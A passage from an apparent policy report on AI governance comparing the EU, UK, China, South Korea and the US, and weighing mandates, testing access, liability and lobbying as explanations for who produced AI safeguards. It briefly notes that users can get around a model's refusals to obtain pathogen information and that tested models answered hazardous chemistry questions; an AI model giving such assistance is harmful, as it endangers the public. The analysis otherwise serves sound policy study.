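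The British data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has had to defend its jurisdiction over a foreign company, as the Garante did. In 2022 it fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, ruling that the ICO lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal revived the case in October 2025. American states rarely face such jurisdictional disputes with companies based in the United States.

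The ICO has also used persuasion. In 2024 it audited companies that sell AI recruitment tools, found that some tools let employers filter out applicants with protected characteristics, and made almost 300 recommendations. If a vendor follows them, a British applicant may benefit without having to prove discrimination in court.

### China

China began regulating what AI services produce before most countries did. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require labels on certain artificial media and consent from people whose faces or voices a user edits. Rules on generative AI, which followed that August, require providers to prevent discrimination and protect children from becoming dependent on the service. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a government security assessment.

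The Cyberspace Administration of China leads this work, and the 2023 rules on generative AI cite its powers under earlier laws on cybersecurity and personal data. It is therefore an established regulator by the same standard as California's Civil Rights Council. The comparison is limited because the Chinese rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values". A filter that blocks criticism of the government is censorship and doesn't count as a safeguard against any of the present harms covered here.

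China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their customisable human-like agents as the date approached. Both companies planned these changes to popular products in response to a binding rule, without a family having to sue.

China's measures against catastrophic risk are mostly voluntary. An official standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework covers loss of control over AI and AI assistance with weapons, but it doesn't bind developers. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. None of the twelve companies with published frontier frameworks at the end of 2025 was Chinese, so outsiders have less to check at Chinese companies than at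 OpenAI or Anthropic.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, covers both kinds of harm. It regulates AI in areas such as hiring, lending and health care, requires notices or labels for generative AI, and adds safety duties for the most advanced models. Those duties apply only to models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology and could seriously affect people. A model trained with half that much computation would count as a systemic-risk model in the EU but would not be subject to the Korean safety duties.

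The act is weaker on catastrophic risk than its threshold suggests. Schwab and colleagues found that its risk-assessment duties refer to concerns such as public health, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights, but not to weapons or loss of control. The act also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

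Privacy law has affected products more quickly. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the privacy regulator's recommendation, then restored them about two months later.

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, South Korea, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They searched official sources until July 30, 2026 for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating AI, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Claude models helped extract the text, and researchers checked each entry against the original. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

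Researchers found 382 provisions in 101 laws, strategies and other documents. Only 85 provisions (22%) were binding, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, though two of them, France and Germany, are bound by EU law. The percentage depends partly on drafting style, because the researchers normally counted each section of a document once.

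The 22% figure understates how much pressure some governments apply. None of Japan's 25 provisions is in binding law, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

Of 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, 113 (78%) existed before they began dealing with general-purpose AI. This resembles the present-harm statement, which credits established regulators, but an old regulator can have new powers. Governments had given 84 of the 113 a formal AI mandate, and the other 29 were working without one.

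According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed analysis counts Article 30 of South Korea's act as one. At most two of the twenty jurisdictions therefore have such a duty. Eleven jurisdictions have public bodies that evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

Bans show a similar gap. Of 127 bans, 90 address a use of AI and 24 address a capability. Only one concerns biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. The researchers excluded national security law, which may contain more of these bans.

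The survey also excluded voluntary company commitments and court rulings, so it can't show whether developers or courts produced most safeguards. It covers governments, few of which have imposed binding rules on the companies that build the most capable models.

### What is particular to the United States

| Jurisdiction | Main public measures against catastrophic risk | Main public producers of safeguards against present harm |
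|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding duties on model developers, plus a voluntary code | EU legislature and data protection authorities |
| United Kingdom | Testing by agreement with developers | Parliament, Ofcom and the ICO |
| China | Official guidance without binding force | Government agencies that write and enforce rules |
| South Korea | Binding duties on a narrow class of models | Legislature and privacy regulator |

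Developers also led in producing safeguards against catastrophic risk outside the United States. Britain and China have no statute comparable to SB 53 that could rival developers' own decisions as a source of safeguards, and the EU built its code around a type of document that developers had invented. Much of this evidence repeats the American evidence, because American companies' models have the same safeguards abroad. China adds some independent evidence, but it is weak because the public record of what Chinese companies do is limited.

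Established regulators also act against present harms abroad, so that part of the claimed split isn't unique to the United States either. The prominence of lawsuits by families, rejected job applicants and state attorneys general does depend on American law. Italian and Irish regulators got changes to ChatGPT and Grok without waiting for anyone to win damages, while Chinese agencies wrote rules for whole classes of products.

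Separate laws for catastrophic risk are another American feature. California had put discrimination and fake images in other bills, so the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 could complain that it neglected those subjects. The same complaint would make little sense against the EU's or South Korea's act, because each covers both kinds of harm. But the EU has postponed its act's rules on hiring, so a single statute can still protect people from one kind of harm years before the other.

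## Explanations from capacity: legal mandates, expertise and model access

The European Commission can order a developer to recall a dangerous AI model, but no American statute clearly gives an agency that power. Public bodies may therefore have produced safeguards mainly where a law let them. They may instead have done so mainly where they understood the technology and could examine it.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If legal mandates (the powers a law gives to a public body) determine who acts, established regulators should be active wherever an older law covers the harmful conduct and mostly absent elsewhere, however much they know about AI. If expertise and access determine who acts, safeguards should come from whoever can test the system. Developers would lead on every harm that is hard to see from outside, including bias in hiring software, and government institutes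 would produce more safeguards as they got better at testing models.

### Which law covers which harm

The table lists the main American laws that let someone act against four kinds of present harm.

| Harm | Law | Who can act | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | Civil Rights Act of 1964; Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 | EEOC; rejected applicants | Compensation; court-ordered changes to hiring |
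| Deception and unfair practices | FTC Act of 1914; state consumer protection laws | FTC; state attorneys general | Orders to stop; limits on future claims; deletion of models |
| Collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 | FTC; state attorneys general | Penalties; court orders |
| Robocalls | Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 | FCC; state attorneys general; people who get the calls | Fines; $500 to $1,500 per call in a private suit |

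These laws prohibit a practice or a result, whatever tool the company uses, so nobody had to amend them for AI. But the children's law covers only the data a company collects from young children, not what a chatbot tells them. Sewell Setzer died at 14 and Adam Raine at 16, so both were too old for the law to cover even their data.

The case histories mostly fit the explanation from legal mandates. Courts and regulators produced all four of the listed safeguards against privacy loss and fraud, which older laws covered well. They produced none of the five for children who use chatbots and neither of the two against fake imagery, which older laws covered poorly. This is a rough test, because it's easy to decide that a law covered a harm well after seeing that someone used it successfully.

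Hiring is the exception, since it has some of the clearest laws but courts and regulators produced only three of the eight safeguards. An agency's leaders can also decide not to use its mandate, as when the EEOC stopped pursuing most disparate impact complaints even though the Civil Rights Act had not changed.

### The missing agency

No similar table exists for catastrophic risk, because Congress hasn't put any agency in charge of it. The next table shows what five public bodies could do about a dangerous model in late 2026.

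| Body | Power over frontier developers | Could it order a safeguard before a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | Tests models by agreement | No |
| The Commerce Department's export-control bureau | Requires licences for exports | Possibly, on a disputed legal basis |
| CISA, the cybersecurity agency | Advises companies; gives binding directives to civilian federal agencies | Only for those agencies' own systems |
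| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | No |
| New York's DIGIT, the office created under the RAISE Act | From January 2027, receives reports and can write rules | Not yet, and then mainly about disclosure |

President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies more work without closing this gap. It requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to need special attention. Developers may then give the government early access to those models. But the order's section on frontier models doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published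 it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

New York's office will have more authority over developers. It will receive quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, can pass them to other authorities and must publish a yearly report, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The office announced its first full-time employee only in September 2026. The state's attorney general, who can seek the penalties, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

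The FTC might partly fill the gap. Its power over unfair practices covers conduct that is "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers, so it doesn't always have to wait for the injury. If a developer advertised a frontier safety framework and didn't follow it, the FTC could also allege deception, as it did against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer". But it would first have to investigate and prove its case, which is slow compared with the release of a new model, and its inquiry into AI developers has not yet led to an order.

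### The export-control order as an improvised mandate

The Commerce Department came closest to acting as the missing agency when it restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. Its letter to the company cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

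Both grounds had weaknesses. The Harvard Law Review points out that the rule on military intelligence applies to a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals generally. The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no underlying technology or code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

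In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers the order's legal basis plausible but criticises the government for acting without standards. A senior Commerce official told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require a review, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the department withdrew it after 18 days, a court may never decide whether it was legal.

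The order may still have made the government's requests harder to refuse. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In *License to Model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks how voluntary government review before release can be when the government has just used export controls against a developer. Just Security explains that export law also lets the department require licences for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department could therefore try using export controls against biological risk too.

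A more secure mandate would probably have to come from Congress. Under the "major questions" doctrine, American courts require an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) therefore conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a system for approving AI models would need new legislation.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on November 10, 2026, would create such a system. Developers would have to give the NSA a powerful model for 30 days before release, and the government could extend the review by another 30. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an agency with too few testers could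 lose its power over a model.

### Why courts usually wait for an injury

Courts have broad powers to order changes, but someone has to bring them a suitable case. In federal court a plaintiff must have *standing*, which means she has suffered a concrete injury, or faces one soon, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how strict the injury requirement can be. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 people claim damages for the reports, but not the other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside the company. It held that a risk of harm alone was not enough for damages, but added that a person facing a serious and imminent risk may be able to seek a court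 order to prevent it.

Someone worried that a chatbot could help start an epidemic is in a weaker position than those 6,332 people. Her risk is no different from everyone else's, and she can't show that an attack is coming soon. If an attack injured her, she would still have to prove that the chatbot had made a difference. The attacker might have found the same instructions in a textbook, and the laboratory trial with 153 beginners couldn't establish whether chatbots helped much.

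A rejected job applicant can show an injury more easily. She can point to the job she didn't get, and if she obtains the employer's records she can compare selection rates. That difference helps explain why courts have dealt with more present harms than catastrophic risks. State courts have their own rules on standing, though, and attorneys general can often sue without showing that anyone was injured. The 2026 public-nuisance suits against OpenAI rely on that freedom.

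### When regulation works better than liability

Even if every victim could sue, liability might not make a developer careful enough. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability, which makes a company pay for harm it has caused, with regulation, which requires precautions beforehand. He identified four conditions that determine which works better. The table applies them to an AI-assisted pandemic and to biased hiring software.

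| Condition | Regulation has the advantage if... | AI-assisted pandemic | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The regulator understands the risk better than the company | Mostly no | Sometimes |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed the company's assets | Yes | Usually no |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims often can't identify or sue whoever harmed them | Yes | Yes |
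| Administrative cost | Supervising companies costs less than handling lawsuits | Unclear | Unclear |

One reason to prefer liability for AI catastrophes is that a developer knows its model better than any official does and can choose the cheapest effective precaution. Catastrophic and present harms differ most in the developer's ability to pay for the damage.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer can pay at most $50 billion, its expected liability is $50 million, or 5% of the expected harm.

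A safeguard that cost $200 million and halved the chance of the disaster would save society an expected $500 million but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $25 million. A developer that thought only about lawsuits wouldn't buy it, despite an expected net gain of $300 million for society.

The $50 billion is an assumption. Some leading developers are worth far more, but a company whose model had just caused a catastrophe would probably lose much of its value before anyone could collect. The example also leaves out the other reasons a developer might be careful, such as its reputation and its employees' wish to avoid a disaster.

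One reply from supporters of liability is that courts could award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish. These would add nothing after a trillion-dollar disaster, because the company would already have run out of money, but they could help after smaller accidents. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed them for company conduct that could easily have caused a catastrophe. If the conduct in the example also had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, punitive damages of $9.5 billion after that accident would add the missing $950 million in expected liability.

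American courts would be unlikely to award that much. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An accident that caused $100 million in harm would therefore normally support at most about $900 million in punitive damages, less than a tenth of the amount needed.

Compulsory insurance would also narrow the gap. Another $50 billion of cover would double the amount available to victims and raise the expected payout to $100 million, or 10% of the expected harm. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge more for riskier models, though they would need a way to estimate the risk without an accident record. A public-nuisance suit avoids the payment problem by asking a judge to stop dangerous conduct before it causes harm, but no judge has ruled on that request in any of the 2026 suits.

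Shavell's analysis gives a good reason why courts should not be the main protection against AI catastrophes. It doesn't explain why developers took on that role, because Shavell recommends a regulator in such cases and the United States never created one.

### What a dangerous-capability test needs

To decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, someone has to test it first, ideally without its safeguards. A model that refuses all questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and a user who gets around the refusals could obtain the answers.

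The tester also needs computing power and specialists. OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, so giving one model ten attempts at each would require 8,980 runs, some of them long. A biology test needs virologists to write the questions and judge the answers. They have to keep the questions secret, because a model trained on them may score well without having the ability being tested.

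Some tests also require classified knowledge. A physicist without a security clearance may not be able to tell whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon is correct, because the correct answer is secret. Developers therefore had a reason to work with the government on nuclear risks before they had to.

Many present harms are easier to study from outside. Workado advertised its claims about its AI detector, so the FTC could learn them without the company's cooperation, and anyone who paid could try the product. A voter can recognise an unwanted robocall without seeing the model that generated the voice.

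The table shows who outside the companies had access to leading models each year.

| Year | Main developments |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The group that became METR tests early versions of GPT-4, but not the final version; Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes in November |
| 2024 | The US institute signs agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, then tests models jointly with the British institute |
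| 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI and continues testing |
| 2026 | CAISI signs agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May |

The first company frameworks appeared when no government had regular access to unreleased models. This timing is the best evidence that expertise and access explain who produced which safeguards, because only developers could have designed and run most of the tests those frameworks required.

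### What the institutes' agreements allow

CAISI's agreements let it test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and officials can run tests in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released to the public. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback.

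NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, names "voluntary product improvements" as one result of the agreements. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI counts as the producer, but it couldn't have fixed the flaws so soon if CAISI hadn't found them. The rule for naming producers therefore understates how much the institutes contribute.

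The government can also change what an institute does. The administration renegotiated the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) described reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

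By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could give CAISI more influence, but critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings to please the industry.

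The centre has a small budget and depends partly on outside expertise. It developed a 600-question chemistry test with the company Scale AI, which then ran it on about 30 models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that the information could also be used to cause harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

New York has created a testing centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). More than 80 scientists will contribute. But the centre can study only what companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it can't examine a model before release. It may have more specialists than CAISI while lacking the access that makes CAISI's work useful.

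### Comparing the explanations

Access alone does not explain who produced safeguards, because regulators acted against biased hiring software without having the data needed to audit it. An auditor needs to know whom the software rejected and the applicants' race, sex or age, and usually only the employer or vendor has those records. California's Civil Rights Council could still write rules for such software, and New York City could require audits, because a law can force a company to keep records, admit an auditor or answer questions in court. The same kind of legal power let California's attorney general learn of more than 80 incidents at OpenAI without running any tests.

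Access obtained through the law has limits. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* reportedly still don't have the applicants' ages. But the hiring cases show that a body with a mandate can sometimes get access. CAISI went from having no agreements in 2023 to having them with five leading developers in 2026, but that access hasn't given it a mandate to order any of them to change a model. Congress may repeat this pattern. An October bill would give NIST several new tasks in AI security, all concerned with voluntary standards and best practices, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

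The Commerce Department's order shows what can happen when a body uses its power without reliable public testing. The department contains both CAISI and the export-control bureau, but the warning about Fable came from a private company. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the problem could make a cyberweapon work. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic said the tester had found only minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. Nobody published a test that could settle the dispute.

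Expertise and access therefore best explain who invented the safeguards against catastrophic risk, while mandates better explain who could make them compulsory. Neither fully explains the record, since the EEOC withdrew despite having both a mandate and decades of experience with discrimination.

The lack of a mandate also needs explaining, because legislators considered stronger powers and rejected them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, a requirement absent from all the later state bills that CSIS compared. California and New York both removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills before they became law. A White House adviser spoke in the spring of 2026 about releasing powerful models only after they were "proven safe", but the June order made the review voluntary. Opposition from developers was one reason for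 such changes.

Another possible reason is that governments often create safety agencies only after a disaster. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Discrimination, fraud and unwanted calls had harmed many people before Congress passed the laws that regulators now apply to AI. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no comparable group of victims to demand a new agency.

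## Explanations from interests: organized victims and developers' incentives

Legislators considering a new safeguard usually hear from people who want it and companies that would have to pay for it. Two theories, both older than modern AI, predict when each side will act. If they are right, the records for catastrophic risks and present harms differ partly because the two kinds of safeguards benefit different people and impose costs on different people.

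### Two theories of regulation

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. He set out the theory most fully in a 1980 book, after sending students to study how government agencies set standards. He wanted to test economists' claim that industries "capture" their regulators, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*.

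| | A few people or companies pay | Many people pay a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people gain a lot** | Interest-group politics | Client politics |
| **Many people gain a little** | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

A law on catastrophic risk is an example of entrepreneurial politics because it slightly lowers everyone's chance of dying in an epidemic, while a handful of developers pay for it. The developers have a strong reason to lobby against it, but few members of the public gain enough to spend months at a state capitol supporting it. Such laws usually need a persistent advocate, such as Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s. A law on children's chatbots is closer to interest-group politics because some families have suffered terribly and will fight the companies. Laws against present harms with organized victims should therefore pass sooner than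 laws against catastrophic risks.

*A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* warns that Wilson's typology is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, adds that Wilson was classifying changes in policy. The relevant cost is therefore the one a new law adds to what a company already spends, so a law that requires what the company already does should meet little resistance.

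The other theory concerns companies that regulate themselves to avoid a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that because campaigning for a law is expensive, a company can prevent a campaign by giving the public part of what it wants.

For example, suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost $30 million. If companies do nothing, the public gains a net $70 million by campaigning. If companies voluntarily adopt safeguards worth $75 million to the public, the law would add only $25 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies benefit if their safeguards cost them less than the law would have.

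If campaigning cost only $5 million, the companies would have to provide more than $95 million worth of safeguards and might as well accept the law. If it cost $100 million, they could do nothing. Self-regulation should therefore be most common when a law is a real threat but campaigning for it would be hard.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies released fewer toxic chemicals where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. The measure is imperfect because members may also avoid polluters' products. The paper also identifies conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off, once the cost of political campaigns is included. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describes a less favourable possibility, in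 which governments agree to weak voluntary programs because industry can block anything stronger. This could be true of the White House's agreements with AI companies.

### Who organized against present harms

Bereaved parents are the most effective example of organized victims. One of them, Megan Garcia, testified before Congress and campaigned for California's SB 243. Lawyers made it much easier for such families to act. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which both represented Garcia, filed seven suits against OpenAI on one day in November 2025. Injury lawyers usually take a share of any award instead of charging in advance, so families can sue without money or a membership organisation.

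Child-safety groups could also press companies through ballot measures, which let Californians pass a law directly, without the legislators whom companies lobby. OpenAI reportedly committed $10 million to the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a chatbot measure that it and Common Sense Media backed jointly and later dropped. This fits the self-regulation theory well, since OpenAI was willing to pay for rules it could accept when stricter ones looked possible. But Common Sense Media was not purely an adversary, because it had formed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024.

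Job applicants are harder to organize because many don't know that software rejected them. Unions and civil-rights groups partly acted on their behalf. California's labor federation sponsored SB 7, the bill on automated firing that the governor vetoed. Civil-rights groups criticised New York City's audit law as too weak. The head of pymetrics, a vendor that already tested its software for bias, supported the law. A company that has already paid for audits can benefit when its competitors have to buy them too.

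Voice-cloning fraud counts against the theory that safeguards depend on organized victims. Its victims have no campaign as prominent as the bereaved parents', yet the FCC and FTC acted under existing powers. Organized victims mattered more where older law was weak, as with fake intimate images and chatbots used by children.

### Who campaigned against catastrophic risks

California passed SB 53 even though there were no victims of an AI catastrophe to campaign for it. Its sponsors were the youth-founded group Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, was the persistent advocate that entrepreneurial politics requires. Labor groups and Anthropic also supported SB 53.

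Philanthropists paid for much of the research and advocacy behind such campaigns. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the movement's funding was not entirely separate from the industry's.

Developers' employees form an unusual part of this constituency. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 people at companies building frontier models published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist,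 Jakub Pachocki.

The signers wanted the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate pause. OpenAI endorsed this aim in a company statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The request would require little of developers at first, so the companies' support is weaker evidence than their agreement to a particular limit would have been.

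Employees can also press for safeguards from inside a company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and their company published the first frontier safety framework. Families harmed by a chatbot cannot press from inside, so they turn to courts and legislatures. This difference helps explain why safeguards against catastrophic risk so often began as company policy. However, employees who own shares in a developer also have a financial reason not to slow it down.

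### Public support without organization

Polls suggest that a lack of public support did not hold back laws on catastrophic risk. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% of American adults worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, compared with 21% who worried it would go too far. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Both questions were general, so the answers don't show which hazards people had in mind.

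Poll results on a bill depend heavily on the wording of the question. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70% of Californians it polled supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support in its own poll. Many respondents had probably learned about the bill from the pollster, and people with such weak opinions are unlikely to call a senator or change their vote. A few hundred motivated parents may therefore influence a legislature more than millions of people who mildly agree with them.

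### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Besides its shutdown requirement, SB 1047 would have made developers take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Companies that failed to do so could have faced lawsuits and penalties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

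OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological and other weapons are matters of national security. It suggested that states work on issues such as biased hiring and deepfakes. This proposal divides regulation by hazard, but it would also have left the most capable models without binding rules until Congress acted.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to enforcement by state agencies. But it had not argued that any particular safety measure was unworkable.

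In a July letter to a legislator, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if California stopped trying to judge safety plans before any harm occurred. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the law California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers publish a safety plan and choose its contents | Yes, though it must cover listed subjects |
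| Enforcement before a disaster mainly concerns missing plans and false statements | Mostly, with penalties also for breaking the plan or not reporting incidents |
| No new state agency | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Yes |
| Liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe | No |

Anthropic described liability as the core of its proposal. Without liability, a company could publish a very weak plan and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 gave Anthropic most of the flexibility it wanted but left out liability, the incentive that was supposed to make that flexibility safe. The law's similarity to Anthropic's letter doesn't prove that the letter shaped it, because the governor had also asked a group of academics and other experts for recommendations after his veto.

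By August 2024, Anthropic (2024) thought the benefits of the amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but it still had doubts about compulsory audits and about letting the attorney general seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

Legislators made further concessions to opponents of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

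These concessions fit Gustavsson's point about the cost of a change, since developers that already had frameworks could comply with SB 53 at fairly low cost. The frameworks may have made the law easier to pass, whereas the self-regulation theory would suggest they might prevent one.

### Four instruments

The record of OpenAI and Anthropic does not fit a pattern of accepting every kind of rule against catastrophes and resisting every kind of rule against present harms. Companies might follow that pattern if developers' incentives explained the claimed split.

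| Instrument | Catastrophic risk | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a policy | Both published frameworks in 2023 | Both publish usage policies |
| Disclosure law | Anthropic backed SB 53; OpenAI lobbied against it, then supported it | Anthropic backed child protection plans in Illinois; OpenAI backed public youth safety policies |
| Outside audit | Anthropic had doubts in 2024; OpenAI backed audits in 2026 | OpenAI backed audits of children's chatbots in 2026 |
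| Damages | OpenAI backed a limit; Anthropic opposed it | OpenAI contests families' suits; Anthropic backed liability for harm to children |

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the governor signed it, though it would have preferred a federal law. In a letter that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI had asked the governor to coordinate state rules with national and international ones. According to PYMNTS, the company proposed that California presume that any developer that had signed the EU's code of practice complied with the state's rules. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code.

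OpenAI's position on audits also changed. By June 2026, it supported both independent audits of protections for teenagers and Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier developers (OpenAI 2026). In August it wrote to California's governor in favour of SB 1119, the bill on children's chatbots, and listed seven kinds of provision it supported (OpenAI 2026). These included age checks and audits but not compensation for injured children.

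The clearest evidence about damages comes from Illinois, where OpenAI supported SB 3444. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability even if its model helped kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the protection would have covered attacks with biological and nuclear weapons. A developer would have qualified if it had a public safety plan and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, according to PPC Land, but Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

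SB 3444 set an unusually lenient standard. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that courts dealing with highly dangerous activities typically don't ask whether the company was at fault. Under the bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless could have owed nothing to the victims of an epidemic.

OpenAI has also fought damages for present harms. In a November 2025 filing in the Raine case, it argued that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death and that he had broken its terms of use. Character.AI defended itself on free speech grounds. A company that loses such a case may owe money in hundreds of others, whereas publishing a safety plan has a fairly predictable cost. OpenAI's resistance to liability is therefore better explained by the financial risk of liability than by whether the harm is present or catastrophic.

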